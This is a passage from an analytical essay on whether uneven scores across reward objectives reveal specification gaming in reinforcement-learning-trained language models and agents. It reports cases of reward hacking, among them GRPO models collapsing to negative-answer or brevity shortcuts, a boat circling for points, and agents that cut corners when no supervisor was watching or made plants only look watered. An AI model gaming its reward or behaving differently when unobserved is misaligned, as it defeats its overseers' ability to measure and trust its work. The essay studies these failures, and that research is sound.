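Taking the minimum of the two rewards gives credit only to responses that earn both, so the theorem doesn't cover it. With the negative-answer reward, this rule prevented a takeover in this model, but the model could earn reward only on the 5 per cent of problems with a negative answer, and it learned less. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the same rule produced 76 per cent negative answers and a pass@4 of 0.051. With the brevity reward, a long correct solution earned nothing while a lucky short guess earned the full reward, and both models ended up guessing.

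Lowering the weight on the easy reward only delayed the collapse. Qwen3-1.7B ended with almost 100 per cent negative answers at every weight from 0.1 to 0.5. This happens because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose none of eight responses to a hard problem is correct and two end in a negative number. With a weight of 0.5, those two get 0.5 and the other six get 0. With a weight of 0.1, the two get 0.1, but the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so their advantage is 1.73 in both cases. A lower weight therefore gives no protection on problems that the model can't yet solve. The larger Qwen3-4B solved more of them, and with a weight of 0.1 it kept a pass@4 of 0.616.

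*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary GRPO mostly follows whichever reward varies most. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98. The paper proposes normalising each reward separately within the group before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

Separate normalisation corrects a mismatch in scale, but it doesn't make a hard reward easier to earn, and it can favour a rare shortcut. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, one is wrong but negative, and three earn nothing. Under the ordinary sum, the four correct responses and the negative one all have an advantage of 0.77. Under separate normalisation, the negative response has an advantage of 1.65, against 0.62 for each correct response, because it is the only one to earn its reward. This makes the method's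 poor results in the experiments by Li and colleagues less surprising.

Another experiment added a penalty for moving away from the untrained model. With the negative-answer reward, a small penalty left 98.5 per cent of answers negative. A penalty a hundred times larger prevented that, but the model learned almost nothing.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose, Trust-Anchored Gating, treats one reward as the anchor and ignores the other unless a response earns the anchor. With correctness as the anchor, the training reward is

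correctness × (1 + λ × easy reward) / (1 + λ).

With λ at 1, a wrong response earns 0, a correct one earns 0.5, and a correct one that also earns the easy reward gets 1. In the same three-action model, this rule reverses the theorem's conclusion, and the probability of an honest attempt converges to 1 whenever η is below 1 and ρ is above 0.

To choose which reward should be the anchor, the researchers train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps. They let each copy write responses and measure how much more probable those responses are under the copy than under the original model. The reward whose copy shows the smallest increase becomes the anchor. The idea is that an exploitable reward leads the model to write text it would almost never have written before.

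In the negative-answer setting, the average log-ratio per token was 4.25 for the copy trained on negative answers and 0.18 for the copy trained on correctness. In the brevity setting, it was 3.47 for the copy trained on brevity and 0.29 for the copy trained on correctness. This gap depends on using text from the trained copies. When the researchers measured the brevity setting on text from the original model, both values were 0.16, because the original almost never writes a nine-token guess.

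The probes identified correctness in every setting tested. However, they rely on at least one reward having no improbable shortcut. A reward that barely moves the model also may not be the one the designer cares about most.

Gating the brevity reward on correctness kept most of the accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B trained with this reward reached a pass@4 of 0.453, and its responses were a third shorter than with correctness-only training. But 39 per cent of its responses were short and wrong, even though such responses received no reward, and 16 per cent were short and correct.

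### How uneven the gamed models are

In an appendix, Li and colleagues report the share of individual responses that earned each reward in the mathematics experiments. These shares suit a dispersion statistic better than pass@4, which gives the model four chances at correctness but only one at the easy reward. The table compares training on correctness alone with training on a combination of rewards. Each vector lists correctness first, and the last row has rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers.

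| Model and rewards | Correctness-only scores | Gap | Gini | Gamed scores | Gap | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative answers, sum | (0.310, 0.036) | 0.27 | 0.40 | (0.021, 0.999) | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, brevity, sum | (0.310, 0.114) | 0.20 | 0.23 | (0.119, 1.000) | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B, negative answers, sum | (0.503, 0.039) | 0.46 | 0.43 | (0.034, 1.000) | 0.97 | 0.47 |
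| Llama-3.1-8B, negative answers, sum | (0.766, 0.075) | 0.69 | 0.41 | (0.061, 0.999) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, negative answers, minimum | (0.766, 0.075) | 0.69 | 0.41 | (0.121, 0.824) | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, three rewards, sum | (0.310, 0.114, 0.036) | 0.27 | 0.40 | (0.016, 1.000, 1.000) | 0.98 | 0.33 |

Every gamed model is very uneven across its objectives, as premise 3 predicts, but with the negative-answer reward every honest model is too. For Qwen3-1.7B, the Gini coefficient rises only from 0.40 in the honest model to 0.48 in the gamed one, and the maximum for two objectives is 0.5. The untrained model has a Gini of 0.41, so a threshold just above 0.40 would leave little room for error.

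The gap works much better for Qwen3-1.7B, where it rises from 0.27 to 0.98, but this depends on the honest model being weak. The honest gap is 0.27 at an accuracy of 0.31, 0.46 at 0.50, and 0.69 at 0.77 (on an easier set of problems). A perfect solver would be correct every time and give a negative answer about 5 per cent of the time, for a gap of 0.95 and a Gini of 0.45.

The three-action model leads to the same conclusion. The shortcut's expected scores are η for correctness and 1 for the easy reward, a gap of 1 − η. The honest attempt's gap is (1 − η)ρ, so the shortcut's gap is 1/ρ times as large. That is a big difference on a hard task and almost none on an easy one. The Gini is even less useful when the rewards are incompatible. If η is 0, both policies have a Gini of 0.5 because each earns only one of the two rewards.

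An honest model that rightly ignores a worthless objective is also unbalanced, but in the opposite direction from a gamed model. Correctness minus the share of negative answers is 0.27 for the honest Qwen3-1.7B and −0.98 for the gamed one. The sign of this difference separates honest from gamed models in every two-reward row of the table, including the row where their gaps are nearly equal (0.69 and 0.70). The gap and the Gini don't include this sign because they satisfy anonymity, meaning that swapping the objectives' scores leaves them unchanged.

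Restoring the sign requires the engineer to know which objective should lead, and an engineer who knows that can often just watch whether that objective is falling. The sign can also mislead. With the brevity reward, the gated model scored 0.282 for correctness and 0.550 for brevity, so the easy reward led by 0.27, but the model's accuracy was close to the 0.310 that correctness-only training achieved.

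In the three-reward run, the Gini coefficient ranks the models in the wrong order, with the honest model scoring as more imbalanced than the gamed one. The gamed model abandoned correctness and collected both easy rewards. Because it neglected only one objective out of three, its Gini is limited to about 0.33. The honest model did poorly on two of the three and has a Gini of 0.40. The Atkinson index with ε = 1 gives the expected order, with 0.29 for the honest model and 0.63 for the gamed one.

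The programs that exit at once seem to show the clearest difference between honest and gamed scores. The honest scores were 0.325 for correctness and 0.318 for finishing within 3 milliseconds, a Gini of 0.01. The gamed scores were 0.000 and 0.984, a Gini of 0.50. However, the correctness scores are pass@4, while the others are shares of individual programs. At least 10.3 per cent of the honest model's programs were correct, because that share was both correct and faster than the human solution. If the true share were that low, the honest Gini would be 0.26, which is still well below 0.50 but far from perfect balance.

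The honest model's balance was also accidental. No correct program finishes within 3 milliseconds, so its 0.318 is the share of its programs that finished that quickly and were wrong. The better Qwen3-4B had a pass@4 of 0.593 and a share of 0.255, which gives a Gini of 0.20. A perfect programmer would have a pass@4 of 1 and a share of 0, which gives a Gini of 0.5, the same as the model whose programs do nothing.

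With the negative-answer reward, the accuracy of a model with 30 billion parameters stayed within about 2 per cent of the correctness-only accuracy for most of training, then collapsed to 0.044. An engineer who measured imbalance halfway through would probably have found nothing unusual.

### When both objectives are worth having

Nobody wants a negative answer, so an honest model has no reason to raise that score. Premise 3 is more likely to hold when every objective matters. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions from retrieved passages, with one reward for correctness and one for citations. On ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, the untrained model scored 0.217 for correctness and 0.389 for citations. Training with equal weights lowered correctness to 0.148 and raised citations to 0.717, and the Gini rose from 0.14 to 0.33. When they instead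 shifted weight during training towards rewards that were lagging, unstable or not improving, the model scored 0.653 for correctness and 0.770 for citations, with a Gini of 0.04. The most accurate model had the most even scores, and the model that lost accuracy had the least even.

The mathematics results are less clear-cut. Qwen3-4B initially scored 0.559 for accuracy, 0.256 for format and 0.564 for length control. After training with equal weights, it scored 0.375, 0.944 and 0.942. The Gini coefficient hardly changed, from 0.15 to 0.17, because the untrained model was already uneven in a different way. The gap between the highest and lowest scores, which rose from 0.31 to 0.57, was more informative.

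The same kind of training lowered the Gini of the weaker DeepSeek-Math-7B from 0.41 to 0.26 and raised its accuracy from 0.085 to 0.159. The method with shifting weights reached an accuracy of 0.186 and a Gini of 0.25. The two trained models look almost equally uneven, mainly because the problems were hard and the format was easy.

Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiment is a more direct test because it also had a held-out measure. They trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. A separate language model compared each translation with the untrained model's version, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no preference.

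| Model | Accuracy before and after | Readability before and after | Gap after | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65, 0.60 | 0.67, 0.90 | 0.30 | 35.6% |
| Sarashina2.2-3B | 0.66, 0.62 | 0.70, 0.86 | 0.24 | 66.0% |

Both models' translations lost a little accuracy and became much more readable, according to the rewards, and their Gini coefficients were similar, at 0.10 and 0.08. But the judge rated Llama's translations worse than before and Sarashina's better. English text could get a readability score of 0.99, and Llama sometimes didn't translate into Japanese at all. A reader couldn't tell this from the two rewards. They come from different scoring programs, so equal scores don't mean equal quality, but the changes during training were also similar for both models.

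A related experiment suggests that the readability reward itself was part of the problem. When Llama was asked to translate into Chinese, 68.7 per cent of its outputs were in some other language, and its win rate was 33.2 per cent. Ichihara and colleagues then added a heavy penalty for text that wasn't Chinese, while still using ordinary GRPO. The share of outputs in other languages fell to 1.2 per cent, and the win rate rose to 71.5 per cent.

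### A search agent with five rewards

Outside these comparisons, the evidence is more anecdotal. Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the run with five reward components mentioned earlier, in which a 4-billion-parameter model answered questions using a search tool. The model earned points for a correct answer and for wording that appeared in the retrieved passages, which Verma calls grounding. It lost points for making many tool calls, repeating searches and writing malformed commands.

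At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference answers on about 26.8 per cent of held-out questions. By step 1000, that had fallen to about 19.9 per cent, while the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding stood at about 88 per cent. Verma dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1302, when responses became too long and the run collapsed, but by these figures accuracy had started to fall at least 300 steps earlier. Doubling the maximum length didn't prevent another collapse at step 1416.

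The scores at step 1000 are uneven, with a gap of 0.68 between grounding and exact matches. The book gives no grounding figure for step 500, so we can't tell how much of that gap developed as accuracy fell. Three of the five parts are penalties, so we can't use a Gini coefficient for the whole vector.

Verma's solution resembles the gate that Li and colleagues use, except that Verma chose correctness as the anchor by hand. Verma's gate multiplies the other four parts of the reward by F/(1 + e^(−F)), where F is the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1. This factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F is 0.5 and 0.73 when F is 1. Verma reports that the hacking stopped, but warns that on a task where almost every answer is wrong, the factor would stay near 0 and the agent would learn nothing from those four parts.

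A run that rewarded only correctness, measured by answer overlap, also collapsed. Its agent searched repeatedly without becoming more accurate. Correctness-only training therefore could not have provided an honest model for comparison with this agent, as it did in the mathematics experiments.

This is one practitioner's account, and its measurements are uncertain. Verma reports that two evaluations of a later version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent, and hasn't found out why they differ. The 7.7-point difference is larger than the 6.9-point fall in accuracy between steps 500 and 1000.

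## Imbalance that is not gaming

Premise 4 is that agents that aren't gaming have fairly even scores. The honest mathematics models that ignored a worthless reward are one exception, though a designer could avoid it by rewarding only things that matter. Pihlakas and Kuriakose documented a more troublesome exception, in which language models abandoned one of two objectives even though both mattered and the reward described them accurately.

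### Two language models in four simple tasks

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in four text-only environments. They ran each model 10 times, with 100 steps per run. At every step the model read the current state, replied with one or two whole numbers, and received a separate reward for each objective.

In the sustainability task, each model harvested potatoes from a stock that regrew more slowly when fewer potatoes remained. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too many. GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum and then harvested too few, cycling pointlessly through harvests of 2, 3 and 4.

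The second task was homeostasis, which means keeping a quantity near a target. Each model chose how much to consume while random shocks pushed the quantity up or down, and sometimes the right choice was to consume nothing. Both models mostly succeeded.

The third task had two such quantities, each with a target of 100. They didn't affect each other, so a model only had to do the easier task twice over, but both models failed repeatedly. In one run, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units of the second resource at step 31, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, until it consumed 325 at step 99. The second quantity finished 10,978 above its target and the first finished 3 above. Pihlakas notes that this behavior makes the rewards negative and that the models ignore them.

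The fourth task is the most useful for testing premise 4. The model could harvest up to 10 units per step, divided however it liked between objectives A and B. The instructions explained that each further unit of an objective would earn less reward the more of it the model had already collected, so the best strategy was to keep the two totals level. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also logged an imbalance metric. Writing T_A and T_B for the totals so far, its published values fit

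imbalance = |T_A − T_B| − 2

in every row except one, which looks like a misprint.

The totals started at 110 for A and 120 for B. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku had brought them to 149 and 151 by step 7, when the metric was 0. It then put 9 units into A and 1 into B in each of the next three steps, and from step 11 on it put all 10 units into A. The final totals were 1076 and 154, and the metric was 920.

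Some runs included a hint that balancing the totals was beneficial. In one of these, Claude 3.5 Haiku alternated between taking 5 units of each and 6 of A and 4 of B. It finished with 659 of A and 571 of B, for a metric of 86. The hint reduced failures but did not eliminate them. GPT-4o mini received the same hint and still put everything into B from step 6, finishing with 125 of A and 1105 of B.

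### Why the collapse is not gaming

The collapsed run looks like gaming whichever reasonable quantity we compare. In the last row of the table below, each objective's reward is the increase in the natural logarithm of its total over the run. A different logarithm base would not change the Gini coefficients.

| Quantity compared | Collapsed run (A, B) | Gini | Near-balanced run (A, B) | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
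| Final totals | 1076, 154 | 0.375 | 659, 571 | 0.036 |
| Amounts harvested | 966, 34 | 0.466 | 549, 451 | 0.049 |
| Logarithmic reward | 2.28, 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.79, 1.56 | 0.034 |

Among Li and colleagues' mathematics models with two rewards, those that gamed the specification had Gini coefficients between 0.37 and 0.48. The collapsed run's coefficient is in the same range.

But the collapsed agent missed about a quarter of the available reward by neglecting B. Its rewards total 2.53, compared with 3.35 for the near-balanced run and a maximum of 3.36 for a run that ends with equal totals. Pihlakas and Kuriakose therefore do not regard the behaviour as true specification gaming. Skalse and colleagues' definition also excludes it, because the stated reward was the true reward here, and it fell.

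An engineer can therefore rule out some false positives by checking the combined reward. In the run that Yuan and colleagues describe, the total rose while accuracy collapsed, as it would in gaming. A total that falls along with the neglected objective suggests a malfunction. The check doesn't help when the designer wants the agent's scores to be uneven, because the total will be high then too.

The cause of the collapse is unsettled. In a later version of their abstract, Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models increasingly copy patterns in their own recent actions instead of following the original instructions. They can't yet explain why this happens only when there is more than one objective. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a similar problem called self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier turns make its later ones worse. It reports the problem in realistic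 tests of agents, including one on web shopping.

Another of Pihlakas and Kuriakose's hypotheses would make the collapse more like gaming. Developers may have trained these models on weighted sums of rewards, which often favour extremes, and the models may have kept favouring extremes in a task that doesn't reward it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose leave open whether the failures come from limited ability, biases in training or misaligned goals inside the model. Under any of these explanations, the models were not exploiting the task's reward.

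The paper's tables include only selected failures, so they show that severe imbalance can occur without gaming, but not how often it does. Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no overall failure rates, but they have published the raw logs of all runs, including successful ones, so that readers can calculate the rates themselves.

### A fixed threshold on the metric

If an alarm goes off when the imbalance metric passes a fixed number, any threshold low enough to catch the collapsing run by step 15 would also flag the near-balanced run. The collapsing run was only at 70 at that step, although the model had already ignored B for five steps, and the near-balanced run ends at 86.

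Setting the threshold at 86 would delay the alarm in the collapsing run only until step 17. A bigger problem is that the metric grows with the length of the run. The near-balanced agent gains, on average, one more unit of A than of B per step. If it continued at this rate for 1,000 steps, its metric would reach 986, higher than the 920 that the completely collapsed agent reached after 100 steps.

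Dividing by the totals solves this particular problem. The Gini coefficient of the totals is 0.095 for the collapsing run at step 15 and 0.036 for the good run at step 100. For the good run, it would be only about 0.05 after 1,000 steps.

The Gini of the totals responds slowly, however, because it includes everything the agent has collected. The Gini of only the latest actions responds faster, but it can be as high for a correct action as for a bad one. If the agent starts with 110 units of A and 120 of B, its best first move is to take 10 units of A and none of B, which makes the totals equal. That action has a Gini of 0.5, the maximum for two objectives.

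Pihlakas has proposed a "runaway flag" that avoids this by comparing the agent's behaviour with the best available action. The flag goes up when a model maximises one objective, contrary to the best action for the task, for more than N steps in a row. A simple handwritten rule, such as favouring whichever total is lower, can define the best action. With N set to 5, the flag would go up at step 14 of the collapsing run, when the metric was only 60. It would never go up in the run that alternates between even and slightly uneven harvests. The method requires somebody to know what the best action is.

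Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta warn in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that averaging over runs can hide a collapse completely. The two collapsed runs described above come from different models and favoured different objectives. Their average totals are 600.5 and 629.5, which gives a Gini of 0.012, lower than that of the near-balanced run.

### Do newer models still do this?

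Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, and far more capable models have replaced them. The closest evidence on later models comes from other tasks.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told language models to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while messages in the simulation pressed them to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o mini drifted away from its goal. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other newer models showed no drift apart from minor fluctuations.

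The newer models did worse when they took over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. This fits the idea that models copy the record of earlier actions and means that a model that rarely starts a collapse may still continue one.

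More recent models can also perform worse when they have more to manage. *FromPitch2Board* (2026) has language models run a simulated football club. GPT-5.6 improved when its role changed from coach to recruiter, but it lost that gain under full management, where it became markedly passive. The results are noisy because each combination of model and role had only eight test seasons. Still, passivity is a poor way to exploit the simulation, so it is more likely that the model had too much to handle.

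### When uneven scores are the right ones

An engineer might still find the alarm useful when an agent is malfunctioning. But other agents have uneven scores because they are doing what they should.

One reason is that the true value of the objectives may be linear, meaning that each further unit is worth as much as the last. Suppose a unit of A is worth 1.1 and a unit of B is worth 1. The collapsed run is then worth 1,338 and the near-balanced run 1,296. The best run puts every unit into A, ends with totals of 1110 and 120, and is worth 1,341. Its Gini is 0.40, so it is even more uneven than the collapsed run. Economists call this kind of choice a corner solution, and they call goods that can replace each other at a constant rate perfect substitutes. If A and B were worth exactly the same, every way of dividing the harvest would be equally good, and imbalance would not be evidence of how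 good the agent is.

Linear value leads to an extreme here because each extra unit of A always means giving up one unit of B. If each further gain on one objective means giving up more and more of the other, the best point may lie in between. For example, if the best attainable scores x and y satisfy x² + y² = 1 and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the best choice is about 0.83 and 0.55, which has a Gini of only 0.10.

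*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) presents a test in which the best policy is very uneven. An agent meets 60 problems of eight types and may create only three tools, each of which then handles every later problem of its type. The reward is the number of problems handled. Three common types average about 17 problems each, and the other five average about two. The agent should wait to see which types recur, then build tools for the three common ones and none for the other five.

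If we ignore the few problems missed while waiting, the ideal scores are (17, 17, 17, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), with a Gini of 0.625. An agent that wasted all its tools on rare types would score (2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which has the same Gini even though this agent handles only 6 problems instead of 51.

Strict priorities can also cause imbalance without gaming. Suppose the operator of the warehouse robot decides that distance from people comes first and that the other objectives matter only for choosing between equally safe policies. The robot should then always creep along the outer wall, which gives scores of 0.40, 0.70, 0.50 and 1.00 and a Gini of 0.19. The dangerous shortcut has a Gini of 0.20, so an alarm that catches it will almost certainly flag this cautious policy too.

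Scores can also look imbalanced when an objective only needs to reach a threshold. If the operator needs 2 metres of clearance and has no use for more, a robot that keeps exactly 2 metres is doing its job. But on the scale where 5 metres earns full marks, its distance score is only 0.40. If its other scores are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the gap between best and worst is 0.55. Giving full marks at 2 metres reduces the gap to 0.15. The operator can fix this false alarm by changing the scale, but rescaling can't make a strict priority look balanced, because in that case the robot really does sacrifice speed and battery charge.

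Some objectives yield nothing until the effort spent on them reaches a threshold. If six problems each take 10 minutes and the agent has only 30, it can solve three by working on just those three, but it solves none if it gives each problem 5 minutes. *R³-Bench* (2026) reports a similar case, in which six problems that need different amounts of work share one budget. For GPT-5.5 under a tight budget, an equal split would have scored close to zero, because hardly any of the correct solutions it had produced for single problems would have fit within their shares.

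Objectives can also differ in difficulty. Suppose a programming agent fixes 98 per cent of the spelling mistakes in a program's documentation and 30 per cent of its timing faults, which are hard to find. The gap is 0.68 and the Gini coefficient is 0.27, but an excellent human programmer might have a similar record. The agent has done as well as it can on both objectives, without sacrificing the hard one for the easy one.

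Wang and Xu's results show how large such a difference can be in a strong model. They measured how often agents built a tool the first time they saw a type of problem, which is usually too soon. In an abstract version of the task about coloured balls, Claude Opus 4.8 did this 4 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 24 per cent. When the models had to write working scripts, the figures rose to 99 and 100 per cent, although the best strategy was the same. If an engineer scored patience in the two versions as separate objectives, Claude Opus 4.8 would get 0.96 and 0.01. Building too early lowered its score in both versions, so this was a failure of ability and not an exploit.

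Testing each objective on its own helps identify such cases. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for language models, requires a model to be good at optimising a single objective before any conclusions are drawn from how it trades one objective against another. By that standard, the homeostasis results are more worrying than the programming example. Both models could keep one quantity near its target but often failed with two, so the difficulty came from handling the objectives together.

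Finally, a task may call for only one of the objectives that an engineer measures. In the stock-market simulation, profit and low emissions were mutually exclusive, and the instructions named the one to pursue. Menon and colleagues measure drift from that goal as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

An agent that puts its whole budget into the assigned goal has a drift of 0, an even split has a drift of 0.5, and complete betrayal has a drift of 1. If the agent invests its whole budget, the Gini coefficient of its two holdings is

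G = |drift − 0.5|

so it reaches its maximum of 0.5 both when the agent is perfectly obedient and when it is perfectly disobedient. An agent that is halfway to abandoning its goal has a Gini of 0. Menon and colleagues observed holdings of this mixed kind when the goal changed partway through a run. Several models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. For this task, a balanced portfolio is the warning sign.

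### The case for expecting balance

A defender of premise 4 can reply that these cases are unusual because people generally want some of everything. Pihlakas and colleagues make this argument from economics. People tend to prefer average results on all their objectives to extreme results on a few, which economists represent with diminishing returns, as in the harvesting task. Some goods are also complements, useful only together. Extra right shoes, for instance, are nearly worthless to someone with only one left shoe.

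The reply is sound for many tasks, but diminishing returns and complements imply different amounts of balance. Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between two objectives. An hour of work earns 4 points on the easy objective or 1 point on the hard one. Let x be the easy score and y the hard one.

| Value of the outcome | Best use of the hours (easy, hard) | Resulting scores | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
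| x + y (perfect substitutes) | 10, 0 | 40, 0 | 0.5 |
| ln x + ln y (diminishing returns) | 5, 5 | 20, 5 | 0.3 |
| the smaller of x and y (complements) | 2, 8 | 8, 8 | 0 |

If the two objectives are perfect substitutes, the agent should ignore the harder one. If returns are logarithmic, it should divide its time equally, but its scores will still be as unequal as the objectives are in difficulty. Equal scores are best only if the objectives are complements and the designer needs them in equal amounts. Cars and wheels are complements, for example, but a factory that makes both should aim for four wheels per car.

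Premise 4 is therefore most plausible when every objective matters to the designer, success on one can't make up for failure on another, and equal scores mean equally adequate results. It is also plausible when returns diminish and the objectives are about equally hard. A company that wants translations to be both faithful and readable may well be in this position, but the operator of a robot that has to put safety first is not.

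A moderate imbalance may reduce an agent's reward very little. In Pihlakas and Kuriakose's harvesting task, which has diminishing returns and two equally easy objectives, an agent could finish with totals of 857 and 373 and still earn 95 per cent of the maximum reward. Its Gini coefficient would be about 0.20, more than five times that of the near-balanced run.

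## Gaming that leaves the scores even

An agent that scores (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) on three measured objectives and 0 on a fourth that nobody measures has a measured Gini coefficient of 0. Including the fourth would raise it to 0.25. Premise 1 excludes this case by requiring that somebody measures the goals the agent sacrifices, but designers often leave goals out. Premise 3 can fail even when they measure every goal, because some kinds of gaming raise every score.

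### Goals missing from the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that a robot with an incomplete reward can push its designer's utility below any level, however low. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, but the robot's reward depends on only J of them, with J smaller than L. They assume that:

- the person's utility and the robot's reward are continuous, and each rises with every attribute it includes;
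- the attributes compete for resources, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that also rises with every attribute;
- each attribute has a minimum value;
- the robot keeps improving its reward towards the highest possible value.

If the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one.

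The main theorem is that the person's utility ends up at or below any chosen level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if, for every level of utility, the possible states with at least that much utility form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, compactness means that any large enough change makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Without compactness, utility may not fall. For example, if utility is x + y and the resource limit is x + y ≤ 10, the robot can move from (5, 5) to (1005, −995) without making the person worse off, because the two attributes are perfect substitutes.

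Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being equally, but the reward includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0, and the site starts with revenue at 2, engagement at 4, diversity at 4 and well-being at 8. Utility, the sum of the four, is then 18. Maximising revenue plus engagement raises both to 7.07 and reduces diversity and well-being to 0, which lowers utility to 14.1. The Gini coefficient of the two rewarded attributes falls from 0.17 to 0, while that of all four rises from 0.25 to 0.50.

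The designers could do better by revising the reward as the robot works. In one of the paper's schemes, they freeze all attributes except the two where a little extra resource adds the most and the least utility. From (2, 4, 4, 8), the robot would trade well-being for revenue until both reached 5.83, which raises utility to 19.7. Repeating this leads towards the best state, with all four at 5 and a utility of 20. In general, the scheme equalises the utility each attribute adds per unit of resource, though the attributes themselves can stay unequal. It requires the designers to know how much every attribute matters, including those they left out.

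### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of an omitted goal. An agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progressing around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

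Like the block-flipping arm, the boat had only one score, so there was no imbalance to measure. Splitting the score among the three targets wouldn't have revealed one, since the boat hit all of them about equally often. Recording progress around the course would have revealed the gaming, even if progress had no weight in the reward. On a scale where a typical human gets 1 for both points and progress, the boat would have scored about 1.2 and 0, for a Gini of 0.5.

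Krakovna and colleagues, in the DeepMind (2020) post, treat the targets as a shaping reward, which rewards intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward depends on the change in some function of the agent's situation, such as the boat's position along the course, so a boat that circles back to where it started gets no net reward (ignoring any discount on later rewards).

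A small reward for an intermediate step can be enough to keep an agent from pursuing the final goal. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the final goal gives a large reward M, but reaching it commits the agent to spending a very long time in an ordinary state. An agent that stays at a rewarded intermediate step instead can collect M/20 on average, more than it would get by pursuing the goal.

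Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found similar behaviour in language models. They converted *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small puzzles, into text. Each puzzle gives the agent a visible reward, while a hidden score measures what the designer wants. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, but it is rewarded for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can earn reward by stepping on and off a single arrow. In Absent Supervisor, taking a short route across a hazard reduces the visible reward only when a supervisor is present. In Tomato Watering, the agent can use a bucket that makes every plant look watered.

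| Puzzle | Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, trained on the puzzle | about 22 | about 0 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, no training on it | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Absent Supervisor | Qwen2.5-14B, trained on the puzzle | about 40 | about 25 |
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini, no training on it | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini, no training on it | 13.3 | 3.4 |

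In Boat Race, the trained models shuttled back and forth on one arrow while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps, but they earned nearly the same visible reward, so no statistic that uses only the visible reward could separate them. Before training, the Qwen2.5 models had poor visible and hidden scores, so the difference between the two came from optimising the visible reward. Using prompts that encouraged exploration, keeping a longer record of past moves and assigning finer-grained credit to individual steps did not prevent the failures in the puzzles where Çağatan and Zhao tried these changes.

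The results without training are weaker evidence of gaming, because the prompts didn't state the goal. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score on Boat Race rose from −9.1 to 22.0. A good hidden score can also be accidental. In a puzzle about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 because it mistook the tile that switches it off for an item to collect. All these models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

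### Why effort follows measurement

Economists described the same mechanism in people decades earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages when they could pay for performance. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to concentrate on the basic skills tested. The paper also mentions a South Carolina teacher who gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

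In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and how hard the worker finds the job depends only on the total effort. Suppose a building contractor will happily work eight hours for a fixed wage, however the hours are divided. Let t₁ be the hours spent on careful workmanship, which the homeowner can't measure, and t₂ the hours spent on finishing punctually, which the homeowner can. If the job is worth t₁ × t₂, the homeowner can ask for four hours of each and get a value of 16. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour on t₂ pay more than an hour on t₁. The contractor then spends no time on workmanship, so the job is worth nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is the best linear contract whenever the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

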